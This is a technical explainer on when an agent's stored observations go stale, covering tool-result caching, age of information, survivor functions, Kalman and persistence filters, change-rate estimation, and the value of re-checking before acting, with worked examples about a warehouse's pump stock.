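A cache can instead choose a lifetime for each request, as Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCaching*, propose. A language model first labels the request as *informational*, such as looking up the weather, or as a *command*, such as sending a message. The label belongs to the request and not to the tool, since the same messaging tool can read messages and send them. The model also suggests a lifetime, guided by these defaults:

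| Kind of request | Lifetime |
|---|---|
| Command | 0 seconds |
| Real-time data | 60 seconds |
| Result of a computation | 300 seconds |
| Static knowledge | 3,600 seconds |

Fixed rules then determine what the cache stores, based on the model's labels. The cache never stores commands or anything with a lifetime of 60 seconds or less, so it always fetches real-time data anew. In a test on 50 requests, the model agreed with human annotators on the request type in 98 percent of cases and on the lifetime in 92 percent. The annotators had estimated the lifetimes themselves, and nobody observed how long the results actually stayed correct, so the second figure only measures agreement between estimates.

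Zhai and colleagues report that their cache cut response times by up to 34 percent but do not report errors from stale results. Their end-to-end tests were unlikely to reveal any, because the questions were about films and facts in Wikipedia articles, which seldom change during an experiment.

*Tool Cache Agent*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, does count such errors. A language model sorts the tools into those that read and those that write. It classifies each reading tool's results as *static*, *transient* or not cacheable, and sets a lifetime where one is needed. For each writing tool, it lists the stored results that a call would make wrong. For example, when an agent deletes order 812, the cache discards its stored details of that order. This is called *invalidation*, which means marking a stored result as unusable because its source is known to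 have changed.

The experiment replayed 582 tool calls from a simulated shop's customer service. Invalidation reduced the number of calls that returned wrong results from 35 to 6. That is about 1 percent of all calls, but only cached results can be stale. The reading tools had 175 cache hits in total, apparently in the run with invalidation, which would make the error rate 3.4 percent of hits. The remaining errors came from side effects that the model had not predicted. For instance, a tool that modifies the items in an order also changes the customer's record, but its inputs do not include the customer's ID, so the cache kept the old record.

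In this test, only the agent's own tools could change the data, and those changes are the easiest for a cache to track. A sale through another system would not trigger any of the cache's invalidation rules. Web caches have the same limit, since a write invalidates stored copies only in the caches it passes through. A cached result's lifetime is the only protection against other people's changes, and the experiment did not test whether the lifetimes were short enough. In a separate test, *Tool Cache Agent* did shorten some lifetimes while running, but only because memory was running low and few results were being reused.

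An operator could measure the missing error rate by running the tool on a small random sample of cache hits and comparing the fresh results with the cached ones. This would also show which tools need shorter cache lifetimes.

Caching is becoming a default. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Its *Caching* (2026) requires servers to attach caching hints to the results of six operations, which include reading a file or other resource but not calling a tool. The proposal behind the rule, *TTL for list results*, defines a lifetime in milliseconds and a field that specifies who may store the result. The protocol's Python client caches results by default and reuses them for identical requests until the lifetime ends. The hints limit how long a client may reuse a result, but they do not record when the information was true. A stock figure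 could be 50 minutes old when it arrives and then stay in the client's cache for another ten.

### When more frequent readings are older

An agent that monitors something takes readings repeatedly, so its latest observation is replaced again and again. Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser studied this situation in 2012, in work that grew out of cars broadcasting their positions to one another. They analyzed the *age of information*, which is the age of the newest reading the receiver has at time t:

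Δ(t) = t − u(t)

Here u(t) is the time when the source took that reading. The age grows by one second per second until a newer reading arrives, then drops to the age of that newer reading, so a graph of age over time has a sawtooth shape.

Suppose the warehouse sends a count every 20 minutes and each takes five minutes to arrive. The age drops to 5 minutes at each delivery and climbs to 25 just before the next, for an average of 15. In general, if D is the gap between two deliveries and T is the age of the reading that arrives at the start of the gap, the area under that tooth is DT + D²/2. Dividing the average area by the average gap gives the average age:

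average age = (E[DT] + E[D²]/2) / E[D]

The D² term means that irregular deliveries increase the average age. If the gaps alternate between 10 and 30 minutes, the warehouse sends just as many counts, but the average age rises from 15 to 17.5 minutes.

It might seem that more frequent readings must always help. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, a survey of the field, explain why they may not. Consider a queue that processes readings one at a time in the order they arrive, with random gaps between arrivals and random processing times. If 1/μ is the average processing time and ρ is the load, meaning the rate of arrivals divided by the rate at which the queue can process them, then:

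average age = (1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

The term 1/ρ is large when readings are rare, and ρ²/(1 − ρ) is large when they pile up in the queue. The average age is lowest at a load of about 0.53, when the queue is idle 47 percent of the time. The table gives the average age for a processing time of one second. The last column is for a queue that keeps only the newest waiting reading.

| Load ρ | First come, first served | Only the newest waits |
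|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.0 seconds | 11.0 seconds |
| 0.53 | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| 0.9 | 10.2 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

In the first-come queue, taking nine times as many readings reduces the age of the receiver's information only from 11.0 seconds to 10.2, because old readings hold up new ones. Discarding old readings removes the problem. Another solution is to take each reading only when the previous one has gone through, which gives an average age of two seconds here.

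This applies to an agent when its readings wait in a queue after the source has taken them. For example, a script might take screenshots of a control panel faster than the model can process them, in which case the model should skip to the latest one. But if an ordinary request for a stock level waits in a server's queue, the wait does not make the figure any older as long as the server looks it up only when it reaches the request, although too many requests may slow the server down.

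Low age is not the same as accuracy, however. Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, object that the age of information goes on rising even while the receiver's information is perfectly correct. Simply recording whether it is right or wrong has the opposite fault, because a machine that has been overheating unnoticed for an hour then counts no worse than one that started a second ago. Their alternative is zero while the receiver is right and grows with the time it has been wrong:

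age of incorrect information = t − V(t) if the receiver is wrong at time t, and 0 otherwise

V(t) is the last time the receiver's information was correct. If, after the count, the warehouse made its first sale at 09:30, the figure of 142 was correct until then. At 13:00, the figure's age is four hours and 50 minutes, but its age of incorrect information is three and a half hours. Maatouk and colleagues also ignore errors within a set tolerance. For an order of 100 pumps, it makes no difference whether the stock is 142 or 141.

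Calculating this measure requires knowing the true state. A source that knows what the receiver currently believes can use the measure to decide when to send an update, and a researcher can use it to score an agent in a simulation. An agent deciding whether to rely on an old reading does not know the true state, so it has to estimate from the reading's age how likely the reading is to still be correct.

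## Estimating whether an old observation still holds

The simplest estimate is that nothing has changed. In *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, Dean and Kanazawa (1989) explain that most planning programs of their time worked this way. Once a fact became true, the program treated it as true until a predicted event made it false. This saves a lot of work, since a robot that picks up a cup does not have to confirm that the walls are still standing. But the program can't drop a fact without identifying the event that made it false. Dean and Kanazawa give the example of a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. He can be fairly sure it will be gone the next time he rides that train, even though he has no idea who will take it or when.

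An agent can justify assuming that an old observation still holds by ruling out every action that could have changed the fact. *The Myth of Domain-Independent Persistence* (1990) finds this step in many logical treatments of the problem. An agent can rule out such actions for a file that only it can edit, but not for a warehouse's stock, because it doesn't see what other customers buy.

Dean and Kanazawa replaced the single rule with a probability that declines over time, at a different rate for each type of fact. Their example is a robot foreman that loads trucks at a factory, where drivers who wait too long give up and leave. The robot has a *survivor function* for each type of fact, which gives the probability that a fact known to be true at one time still holds after a given interval. The probability that a truck is still at the dock might fall by 5 percent every 15 minutes. An hour after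 seeing the truck arrive, the robot would estimate a 0.95⁴, or 81 percent, chance that it is still there.

### A constant change rate

The truck's survivor function has a constant *change rate*, λ, which is the chance per unit of time that a fact which still holds stops holding. Let S(t) be the probability that a fact still holds at time t after someone verified it. To hold a moment dt later, it must hold at t and then not change during that moment:

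S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − λ dt)

The probability therefore falls at a speed proportional to its current value, dS/dt = −λS. Since S(0) = 1, the solution is:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

For the truck, λ is about 0.205 per hour. A fact with a constant change rate λ lasts 1/λ on average. Its half-life, the age at which there is a 50% chance it has changed, is 0.69/λ.

An agent can also use the formula to work out how long it can reuse an observation at a given level of confidence. The probability that the observation still holds falls to 95 percent at an age of 0.051/λ, about a twentieth of the average time between changes. For a fact that changes once a month on average, that is a day and a half. The 10 percent rule that web caches use when a page has no expiry date allows more risk. If a page last changed one average interval between changes ago, the chance that it is still current at the end of its cache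 lifetime is 90 percent.

With a constant rate, the chance that a fact still holds doesn't depend on how long it had been true before the agent observed it, which the agent seldom knows. The agent does need the age of the observation, but if the tool gives no measurement time, it can average over the possible ages. For example, if λ is 0.1 per hour and the reading is equally likely to be any age from zero to ten hours, the probability that it still holds, e^(−λt), averages 63 percent.

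### Facts that can change back

A road that has closed may reopen, and a meeting room that someone has booked may become free again. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, a system that decides when an agent should re-check its notes, model such facts with two rates. The fact departs from its recorded value at rate λ and returns to it at rate μ. Let q be the probability that the record is currently wrong. It rises as correct records become wrong and falls as wrong ones become correct again:

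dq/dt = λ(1 − q) − μq

If the record was correct at time zero, the solution is:

q(t) = λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ+μ)t))

The probability of a mismatch approaches λ/(λ + μ) at the combined rate λ + μ. When λ and μ are both 0.1 per hour, the limit is 50 percent:

| Age | Chance of mismatch if the fact can change back | Chance of mismatch if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9% | 10% |
| 5 hours | 32% | 39% |
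| 24 hours | 50% | 91% |

The return rate matters a great deal for an old observation but hardly at all for a recent one. Without it, an agent would eventually become almost certain that every old note is wrong. When Wu and colleagues set the return rate, μ, to zero in their system, its success rate fell by 5 percentage points.

The right formula depends on what the agent needs to know. An agent deciding whether to drive down a road needs to know whether the road is open now, so the two-state formula applies. If it is deciding whether a vaccine is safe to use, it needs to know whether the refrigerator stayed cold the whole time. A refrigerator that warmed up and cooled down again matches its old reading, but the vaccine may be ruined, so the agent should use e^(−λt). This simpler formula also suits facts that can take many values, such as a share price, which may never return to the same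 figure.

### Quantities that drift

For a quantity, the chance that the old figure is still exactly right is often not very useful. By 13:00 the stock is almost certainly no longer 142, but the wholesaler's agent needs to determine whether at least 100 pumps are left.

The *Kalman filter*, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is a standard method for tracking such quantities. It stores an estimate and a *variance*, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Between measurements, it carries out a prediction step that moves both of them forward in time. For a single quantity, the step is:

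new estimate = F × old estimate + u

new variance = F² × old variance + Q

F describes how the quantity changes by itself, u is the expected effect of known influences, and Q is the uncertainty that unpredictable events add at each step.

Suppose the warehouse sells 15 pumps an hour on average, with a variance of 100 per hour because order sizes vary, and that its count of 142 at 08:10 had a variance of 4. Pumps do not appear or disappear by themselves, so F is 1. By 13:00, 4.83 hours later, the estimate has fallen to 142 − 15 × 4.83, or about 70. The variance has risen to 4 + 100 × 4.83, or about 487, a standard deviation of 22 pumps. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that at least 100 pumps are left is about 8 percent. The agent can calculate this without contacting the warehouse, but it should check the stock before promising 100 pumps.

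When a new measurement arrives, the filter combines it with the prediction and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. A count of 37 with a variance of 4 would move the estimate from 70 almost all the way to 37. That count is only about one and a half standard deviations below the prediction, so it would not be alarming. If the count were 900, the reading or the sales model would probably be wrong.

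In the stock example, uncertainty grows for as long as nobody counts the pumps. Other quantities tend to return to a usual level, and their uncertainty has a limit. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, give the formulas for this case. If x was the last reading, m is the long-run average and ρ is the fraction of any deviation that remains after one period, then after a periods:

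estimate = m + ρᵃ(x − m)

variance = S² × (1 − ρ²ᵃ)

S² is the quantity's ordinary long-run variance. Suppose a server usually runs at 40 percent load, an agent reads 80 percent, and ρ is 0.8 per hour. The estimate falls to 72 percent after one hour, 60 percent after three and 44 percent after ten. By then the variance has reached 99 percent of its maximum, so the old reading is hardly more useful than knowing the server's average load.

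The accuracy of these predictions depends on the accuracy of the model. The calculated variance depends on Q, not on what happens after the observation. If a delivery of 500 pumps arrives unannounced at noon, the filter's estimate will be far too low and its uncertainty far too small.

### Checks that can be wrong

The formulas so far assume that the original observation was correct. Robots can rarely assume this, because an object detector can miss a chair that is there or report one that is not. *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments* (Rosen, Mason and Leonard) introduced the *persistence filter*, which estimates whether each feature on a robot's map still exists. The filter combines a survivor function with the detector's probability of missing a feature that is present, P_M, and its probability of reporting one that is absent, P_F.

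Suppose the robot saw a chair some time ago, and the survivor function now puts the chance that it is still there at S. The robot looks again and does not detect it. By Bayes' rule:

P(chair still there) = S × P_M / (S × P_M + (1 − S) × (1 − P_F))

If S is 80 percent and both error rates are 20 percent, one failed detection lowers the probability that the chair is still there to 50 percent. A second failure immediately afterwards lowers it to 20 percent, and a third to 6 percent. Detecting the chair at the first look would have raised the probability to 94 percent. Between looks, the probability declines along the survivor function. The robot can delete the chair from its map once the probability falls below a chosen threshold.

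Rosen and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation. They compared it with a simple method that treats the latest detection as the truth, which is roughly what an agent does when it relies on its last tool output. A filter with the correct survivor function tracked the true state best in every setting. One with a general-purpose survivor function beat the simple method in most settings, but did worse when the detector was accurate and visits were rare, because the probability it assigned to the feature's presence declined even while the feature was still there. Both versions were much better than the simple method for deciding when to remove a feature. In *Long-Term Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, Deng (2023) later used a persistence filter in a mapping system to sort points into static, semi-static and dynamic, and removed the dynamic ones.

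The same reasoning applies when an agent searches the web for signs of a change. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that a mayor is still in office, and that if the mayor had left, a search would find the news 60 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the mayor is still in office rises to only 96 percent, since the search could have missed news of a departure.

The persistence filter treats the errors of different looks as independent. The errors may be nearly independent when a camera views a chair from several angles, but repeated requests that return the same cached page provide only one independent look. The filter also assumes that a feature never returns after it disappears, so a fact that can change back needs the two-state model.

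### Estimating the change rate

All of these methods need a change rate. If an agent can see when each instance of a fact begins and ends, it can calculate the average duration. Dean and Kanazawa did this for their trucks in a simulation of 300 working days. A robot that learned how long each class of truck tended to wait loaded 79.2 percent of them, while one that served trucks in order of arrival loaded 68.1 percent. A robot that knew the true probabilities loaded 79.6 percent. Fewer than 20 observed departures were enough to bring the learned survivor function within 1 percent of the true one, at least initially.

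An agent usually has less information, because it sees the source only when it checks. If a page has changed since the last check, the agent can't tell whether it changed once or ten times. Dividing the number of changes it noticed by the total time therefore underestimates the rate of change, and making more checks at the same interval doesn't fix this.

The correction follows from the survivor function. If changes occur independently at a constant rate, which statisticians call a *Poisson process*, the chance of finding no change after an interval C is e^(−λC). The fraction of looks that find no change is an estimate of that probability, so the agent can solve for λ. Grimes and O'Brien (2008), in *Microscale Evolution of Web Pages*, use a version by Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina that also works when every look finds a change. With n equally spaced looks, of which X found a change:

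λ = −ln((n − X + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) per interval

Suppose an agent reads a file once a day for 30 days and finds that it has changed on 18 of them. The simple estimate is 18/30, or 0.6 changes a day, and the corrected estimate is 0.89. The simple rate gives a 55 percent chance that a day-old reading still holds, while the corrected rate gives 41 percent. The file stayed the same on 12 of the 30 days, or 40 percent, which is much closer to the corrected figure.

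Grimes and O'Brien, who worked at Google, downloaded thousands of fast-changing pages every hour. Fewer than 5 percent of the pages had changed at every visit, but the corrected estimate suggested that up to 25 percent changed at least once an hour on average.

If the agent never finds a change, the formula gives a rate of zero, which the observations can't establish. After 30 daily checks without a change, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 per day, since a file with that rate would have a 5 percent chance of staying the same for 30 days.

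Agents also tend to look at irregular times, in which case the best estimate is the λ that makes the full set of observations most probable. For example, suppose a page had not changed after one hour but had changed ten hours later. The probability of those observations is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−10λ)), which is highest when λ is about 0.24 per hour. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (Avrachenkov, Patil and Thoppe, 2020) presents methods that update the estimate after every look, using only whether the page had changed.

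An agent estimating how often a page changes should count only changes to the fact it needs. A shop's page may show new advertisements every minute while its telephone number stays the same for years. If the agent mostly checks when it already suspects a change, it will overestimate the rate, because it will find changes more often than it would at random times.

### Starting without a history

An agent that has read a source only once has nothing to compare. It can start with a *reference class*, a group of similar facts whose change rate somebody knows. Rosen and colleagues suggest this for robots, which could learn separate rates for chairs and coffee cups. An agent's classes might be prices, configuration files and statutes. The average times in this table are invented to show how much the class matters:

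| Class | Average time between changes | Still holds after 1 day | Still holds after 30 days | Age at which the chance falls to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in an online shop | 5 days | 82% | 0.2% | 6 hours |
| Configuration file | 60 days | 98% | 61% | 3 days |
| Section of a statute | 5 years | 99.9% | 98% | 3 months |

An operator could replace these averages with measured ones by logging how often re-checks find a change in each class.

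As the agent gathers evidence about a particular source, it should rely less on the average for that source's class. A simple method is to treat the class average as a small amount of earlier data. If the agent counts the average for configuration files as one change in 60 days, and a file's version history then shows four changes in 20 days, the combined estimate is five changes in 80 days, or one every 16 days. This is closer to the file's own interval of 5 days than to the class average of 60, but the class average still affects the estimate.

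A reference class can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues found that re-checking on a schedule based on published half-lives worked well while those half-lives matched the simulated world. When they stopped matching, success fell from 68.3 to 46.7 percent.

If the agent can't even name a class, it can average over a wide range of possible rates. Rosen and colleagues give every order of magnitude equal weight, so that a rate between once an hour and once every ten hours is as likely as one between once every ten hours and once every hundred. With a range from once an hour to once every 10,000 hours (about 14 months), the chance that a fact still holds is:

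| Age | Chance that the fact still holds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 1 day | 59% |
| 1 week | 38% |
| 30 days | 23% |

Confidence in an old observation falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because a fact that has lasted a week is probably one that changes slowly. The figures depend on the range, so an agent should use them only until it has a better estimate.

### When the change rate is not constant

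A constant rate is convenient but often wrong, as Dean and Kanazawa noticed in their truck example. Most drivers will wait for a while, and then many leave at around the same time, whereas the exponential curve falls fastest at the start. A robot that used this curve might load the most recently arrived truck first, since its driver seemed most likely to still be there, and lose the driver who had been waiting longest. Dean and Kanazawa therefore added a delay during which confidence does not fall. With this kind of curve, it does matter how long the fact had been true before the agent observed it.

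Many changes follow a schedule. Among web pages that changed about once a day on average, Grimes and O'Brien found far more gaps of exactly 24 hours between changes than a constant rate would produce. Nearly 20 percent of the pages in their sample fitted a pattern of regular hourly changes better than one of random changes. Pages also changed less at night and even less at weekends. The evidence against constant rates was mixed, because few pages strictly followed a Poisson process but only a small share departed from it significantly.

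An agent can allow for a schedule by letting the rate vary over time. The survivor function then depends on the total risk since the observation:

S(t) = e^(−total risk), where total risk is the sum of λ over the time that has passed

Suppose a supplier changes a price only during office hours, from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, at an average rate of 0.05 changes per hour. An agent reads the price at 16:00 on Friday and needs it at 10:00 on Monday. The reading is 66 hours old, but only two of those hours were office hours, so the chance that it still holds is e^(−0.1), or 90 percent. If the agent assumed that the same number of changes were spread evenly over the week, it would estimate 46 percent. For a price read at 09:00 on a Tuesday and needed at 17:00 that day, the same assumption would give an estimate of 91 percent, when the true chance is 67 percent.

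Changes also come in bursts. Imagine that a programmer works on a file once every 30 days on average and saves ten edits over five hours each time. The average rate is one edit every three days, which would give an hour-old reading a 99 percent chance of being current. In the middle of a session, when edits arrive twice an hour, the real chance is about 14 percent. Between sessions, the average rate is too high. It would give a week-old reading a 10 percent chance of still holding, but the chance that no new session has begun is 79 percent. A recent modification time therefore suggests that another change may follow soon, and an agent could use a higher rate until the file has been quiet for a while.

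Facts can also change together. If a plan depends on ten facts that change independently, and each has a 95 percent chance of still holding, the chance that all ten hold is about 60 percent. If the ten facts are settings that change only when a company releases new software, the chance is 95 percent, because either all of them have changed or none has. An agent that finds one of these settings has changed should therefore stop relying on its old observations of the other nine, whereas a change in one independent fact would leave the others as reliable as before.

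Nobre, Heckman and colleagues designed robot maps that account for nearby features often persisting for similar lengths of time. If a table has gone, the cups on it have probably gone too. An agent could group its observations by what is likely to change them, such as a release, a price update or a staff reorganization, and re-check one observation in a group to help estimate whether the others still hold.

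### When equally old sources agree

Agreement between sources is usually reassuring, but they may agree only because they share the same old information. If two dashboards both display the warehouse's 08:10 count of 142 pumps, both will still show 142 at 13:00, however many pumps are left by then. Their agreement confirms only that they copied the count correctly.

Independent observations have a similar limit if they are equally old. Suppose three inspectors, each right 90 percent of the time, checked a lift at 09:00, and it was equally likely beforehand to be working or broken. If all three found it working, the chance that it was working at 09:00 is 99.9 percent. But if lifts like this break down at a rate of 0.1 per hour and repairs take days, the chance that it is still working at 14:00 is only about 61 percent. That figure would still be about 61 percent if a hundred more inspectors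 had found the lift working at 09:00, but it would be higher if one had found it working at 13:55.

Forecasts based on old readings can even converge as they become less reliable. Shrestha and colleagues call this *stale consensus*. They consider two forecasters who use the same correct model of a quantity that tends to return to its average, but who last observed it at different times. As both observations age, both forecasts move toward the long-run average, and so toward each other. If the newer observation is m periods old and the other is g periods older, the expected squared difference between the forecasts is:

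disagreement = S² × ρ²ᵐ × (1 − ρ²ᵍ)

With S² = 1, ρ = 0.8 and a gap of two periods, the results are:

| Ages of the two observations | Variance of each forecast | Expected squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 periods | 0.36 and 0.74 | 0.38 |
| 4 and 6 periods | 0.83 and 0.93 | 0.10 |

Three periods later, the forecasters disagree much less, although both know less about the current state. This happens because the quantity tends to return to its average. For a quantity that drifts without this tendency, the expected disagreement stays the same however old both observations become.

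Shrestha and colleagues point out that a program coordinating several AI agents could mistake stale consensus for reliable agreement if it checked only whether their answers matched. They recommend that it also track when each agent's information was observed at its source. If five agents agree but all relied on last night's database copy, the program should treat their answers as one observation from last night. If a sixth agent has read the live database and disagrees, its answer may well be right despite being outnumbered.

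## Deciding whether to check again before acting

When the customer asks at 13:00 for 100 pumps, the wholesaler's agent has four options. It can use the 09:00 stock figure without checking it, or check the stock again first. It can tell the customer the figure and how old it is, and let the customer decide how much to rely on it. Or it can ask someone else, such as a colleague who can look at the shelf.

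When deciding whether to check again, the agent has to consider how likely the reading is to be out of date, how much harm a wrong figure would do, and what resources a check would use.

### An age limit

Let c be the cost of a re-check, and let L be the *avoidable loss*, which is how much worse things turn out if the agent acts on a stale reading than if it had known the current state. Both need the same unit, such as money, minutes or steps. If p is the chance that the reading is stale, using it unchecked has an expected avoidable loss of p × L. A reliable re-check removes that loss at a cost of c, so the agent should re-check when:

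p × L > c

For a fact with a constant change rate λ, p is 1 − e^(−λt) at age t. Setting this equal to c/L and solving for t gives the age beyond which a re-check is worth its cost:

age limit = −(1/λ) × ln(1 − c/L)

Suppose a fact changes every 10 hours on average, so that λ is 0.1 per hour, and a check costs 1:

| Avoidable loss L | Chance of change that justifies a check | Age limit |
|---|---|---|
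| 1 or less | None | None |
| 2 | 50% | 6.9 hours |
| 5 | 20% | 2.2 hours |
| 50 | 2% | 12 minutes |
| 500 | 0.2% | 1.2 minutes |

When L is much larger than c, the age limit is roughly the average time between changes multiplied by c/L, which here is 10 hours × 1/50, or 12 minutes. A web cache's freshness lifetime is also an age limit, but the cache applies the same one to every reader of the page, whether they are browsing or about to place a large order.

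L includes only the loss that a check could prevent. If an agent books the wrong meeting room and can cancel for free, L is the minute it takes to cancel. If the booking is non-refundable, L is the price of the room. c includes the delay caused by checking as well as any fee, so for a ten-second check, c may be small when an agent is answering an email and very large when it is bidding at the end of an auction.

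For a fact that can change back, the chance of a mismatch levels off at λ/(λ + μ), so there may be no age limit. If a road is closed half the time, a morning note that it is open is never more than 50 percent likely to be wrong. A check that costs more than half of L is then never worthwhile, however old the note is.

### When a check can change the decision

The age limit assumes that an agent that doesn't check will use the reading. Often it has an alternative, such as declining the order, and the check is useful only if it could change which of the two the agent chooses. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the *value of information*, following a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a formula for the case of two possible states. If q is the chance that the fact has changed:

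value of checking = min over actions [q × loss if changed + (1 − q) × loss if unchanged] − [q × smallest loss if changed + (1 − q) × smallest loss if unchanged]

The first part is the expected loss of the best action the agent can choose without knowing the state. The second is the expected loss if the agent learns the state before picking the best action for that state. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when the same action is best in both states.

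Suppose that promising pumps the warehouse doesn't have costs the wholesaler $500, and turning away an order it could have filled costs $100. Using the earlier sales model, with an average of 15 pumps sold per hour since the count at 08:10, the value of a check depends on when the order for 100 pumps arrives:

| Time of order | Chance that fewer than 100 are left | Best choice without a check | Value of a check |
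|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 0.08% | Promise | $0.40 |
| 10:00 | 14% | Promise | $72 |
| 11:00 | 51% | Decline | $49 |
| 13:00 | 92% | Decline | $8 |

As the reading ages through the day, the value of a check rises and then falls. By 13:00 the pumps are probably gone, so the agent could decline without checking and would rarely be wrong. If a check costs $1, it should still check at 13:00. If a check requires a $20 phone call to the warehouse, it should call at 10:00 or 11:00 but not at 09:00 or 13:00.

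An order for five pumps would hardly justify a check at any of these times, because the warehouse almost certainly has five. A check is also worthless if the agent will go ahead whatever the result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that checking does not change the expected loss of an action the agent will take anyway. Some results make the action look safer and others make it look riskier, and on average these cancel out. An agent that valued checks by how much they reduced the expected loss of a fixed action would therefore never check.

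Two checks can also be useful together when neither is useful alone. Suppose an agent will ship a parcel only if it is confident of both the address and the customs code, and it doubts both. Confirming either one would still leave too much doubt to ship, so an agent that considers one check at a time would make neither. In one configuration that Wang and colleagues tested, the agent carried out 100 percent of the safe actions when it looked two checks ahead, up from 17 percent.

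### Unreliable checks and irreversible actions

If a check finds only 60 percent of changes, it prevents 60 percent of the avoidable loss. The condition for checking becomes p × 0.6 × L > c, and the age limit for L = 5 rises from 2.2 to 4.1 hours. An agent should use an unreliable check less often than a reliable one with the same c.

When the stakes are high, an unreliable check may not be enough to justify acting. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent should use the address without checking if it is sending routine printed documents, but confirm it first if it is sending a valuable item, even though the note and its age are the same in both cases. They prove that as the stakes rise, the best choice can go from using the address to re-checking it, and then to declining without a check.

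For instance, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the address is wrong. A check costs 1 and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, and declining to ship costs 10. Their formulas then give:

| Loss if the parcel goes to a wrong address | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 20 | Ship without checking |
| 20 to 320 | Check, and ship only if the check confirms the address |
| Above 320 | Decline without checking |

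Even if the check confirms the address, the address still has a 2.7 percent chance of being wrong. With 400 at stake, the expected loss is 10.8, which is more than the cost of declining. The agent would decline whatever the check showed, so the check is not worth making. A perfectly reliable check would be worth making at any higher stakes, as long as it cost less than 8. For an expensive and irreversible action, the agent therefore needs a more reliable source, such as the recipient.

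Wang and colleagues built these rules into AMV-Guard, a program that reviews an agent's actions before they take effect. In one experiment, they kept the actions and stored facts the same and varied only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss actions, 15.8 percent of the medium-loss ones and 62.8 percent of the high-loss ones. At the high level, it let no harmful actions through and completed the 33.6 percent of actions that were safe. A rule based only on freshness never checked anything and let all the harmful actions through. At the medium level, however, AMV-Guard let harmful actions through in 64.2 percent of cases, nearly as many as the freshness rule's 66.4 percent.

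In a broader test with many deliberately altered facts, an agent that made every available check still took harmful actions in 23.7 percent of cases, because it did not assess whether the results were reliable enough to act on. AMV-Guard reduced that rate to zero with 38 percent less spending on checks. In a second environment, it cut harmful actions from 19 percent to 8, but the agent's task success also fell, from 35.5 percent to 28.

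These calculations require an estimate of the loss, which may be hard to make for something like deleting a colleague's research data. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a rule that does not need one. The agent lists the states of the world that are plausible given its evidence, and acts only if the action is safe in all of them.

In their example, an agent remembers that a folder holds temporary files and is about to delete it. Since then, somebody may have turned the folder into a link to shared results. Looking up who owns the folder and whether it is a link would settle this. Asking the user "are you sure?" might not, because the user may not know about the link either. If doubt remains, the agent can move the files somewhere recoverable instead of deleting them, or it can wait for more evidence, refer the decision to a person, or give up.

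Akewar and Ranjan tested the rule in a simulation without a language model. An agent that acted on the most plausible state did something unsafe in 41.2 percent of cases. With the rule, this fell to 2.6 percent, and the agent made an average of 0.55 checks per case. An agent that followed the rule but could not check was about as safe, but it had to wait, refer the case or give up 52.8 percent of the time. The simulation always included the true state among the possibilities. A real agent might never consider that the folder could be a link, and the rule does not protect against possibilities the agent hasn't listed.

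### Choosing what to check with a limited budget

An agent with many stored notes can't keep checking them all, because each check takes time away from its task. ERRAND, the system by Wu and colleagues whose two-rate model appeared earlier, calculates what it would be worth to check each note:

value of checking = min(q × ℓ, (1 − q) × g)

Here q is the chance that the note is wrong, ℓ is the loss from using a wrong note, and g is the gain the agent misses by not using a correct one. With ℓ = $500 and g = $100, the formula gives the values in the pump table. The value is zero when the agent is certain that the note is right or certain that it is wrong, and highest when q is g/(g + ℓ), which is 17 percent for the pumps.

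ERRAND multiplies this value by how often the agent uses the note and by how long the answer should remain useful, and reduces it for distant sites. It then divides by the number of actions the check would take. The agent checks only if the result exceeds a threshold, which rises when checks are using up the budget.

An agent gets some evidence from its ordinary work, without making a separate check. For example, an agent that walks down a path to make a delivery learns that the path is open. ERRAND compares everything the agent observes with its notes, including notes it has stopped using because they seem doubtful. It then needs separate checks only for things the agent rarely comes across.

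Wu and colleagues tested ERRAND in a simulated world where a small language model, Qwen3-8B, carried out deliveries and other tasks for 2,000 steps. The model started with 26 correct notes, but paths closed and prices changed without notice. An agent that never made a special trip to check its notes succeeded in 85.8 percent of the steps that relied on notes that were still correct, and in 6.3 percent of those that relied on outdated ones.

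They compared ERRAND with *eager checking*, in which the agent checks its most doubtful note whenever the budget allows:

| Policy | Steps spent on checks | Success overall | Success when using a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| Eager, no limit | 70.7% | 67.4% | 59.9% |
| ERRAND, no limit | 11.0% | 71.4% | 58.6% |
| Eager, at most 12 actions per 100 steps | 12.1% | 61.9% | 56.0% |
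| ERRAND, at most 12 actions per 100 steps | 10.9% | 71.9% | 57.8% |

Without a limit, eager checking took more than six times as many steps as ERRAND and had lower overall success. Its success when using a note was higher, but by less than the usual variation between runs. The overall measure also gives an agent credit for avoiding wrong notes, which ERRAND did better.

One note in the simulation recorded which fuse an item needed. The eager agent checked the note at step 503, but the requirement changed at step 641, and a delivery that relied on the note failed at step 720. The ERRAND agent had not checked this note separately, but it learned the new requirement at step 690 while checking something else nearby, and its delivery at step 722 succeeded.

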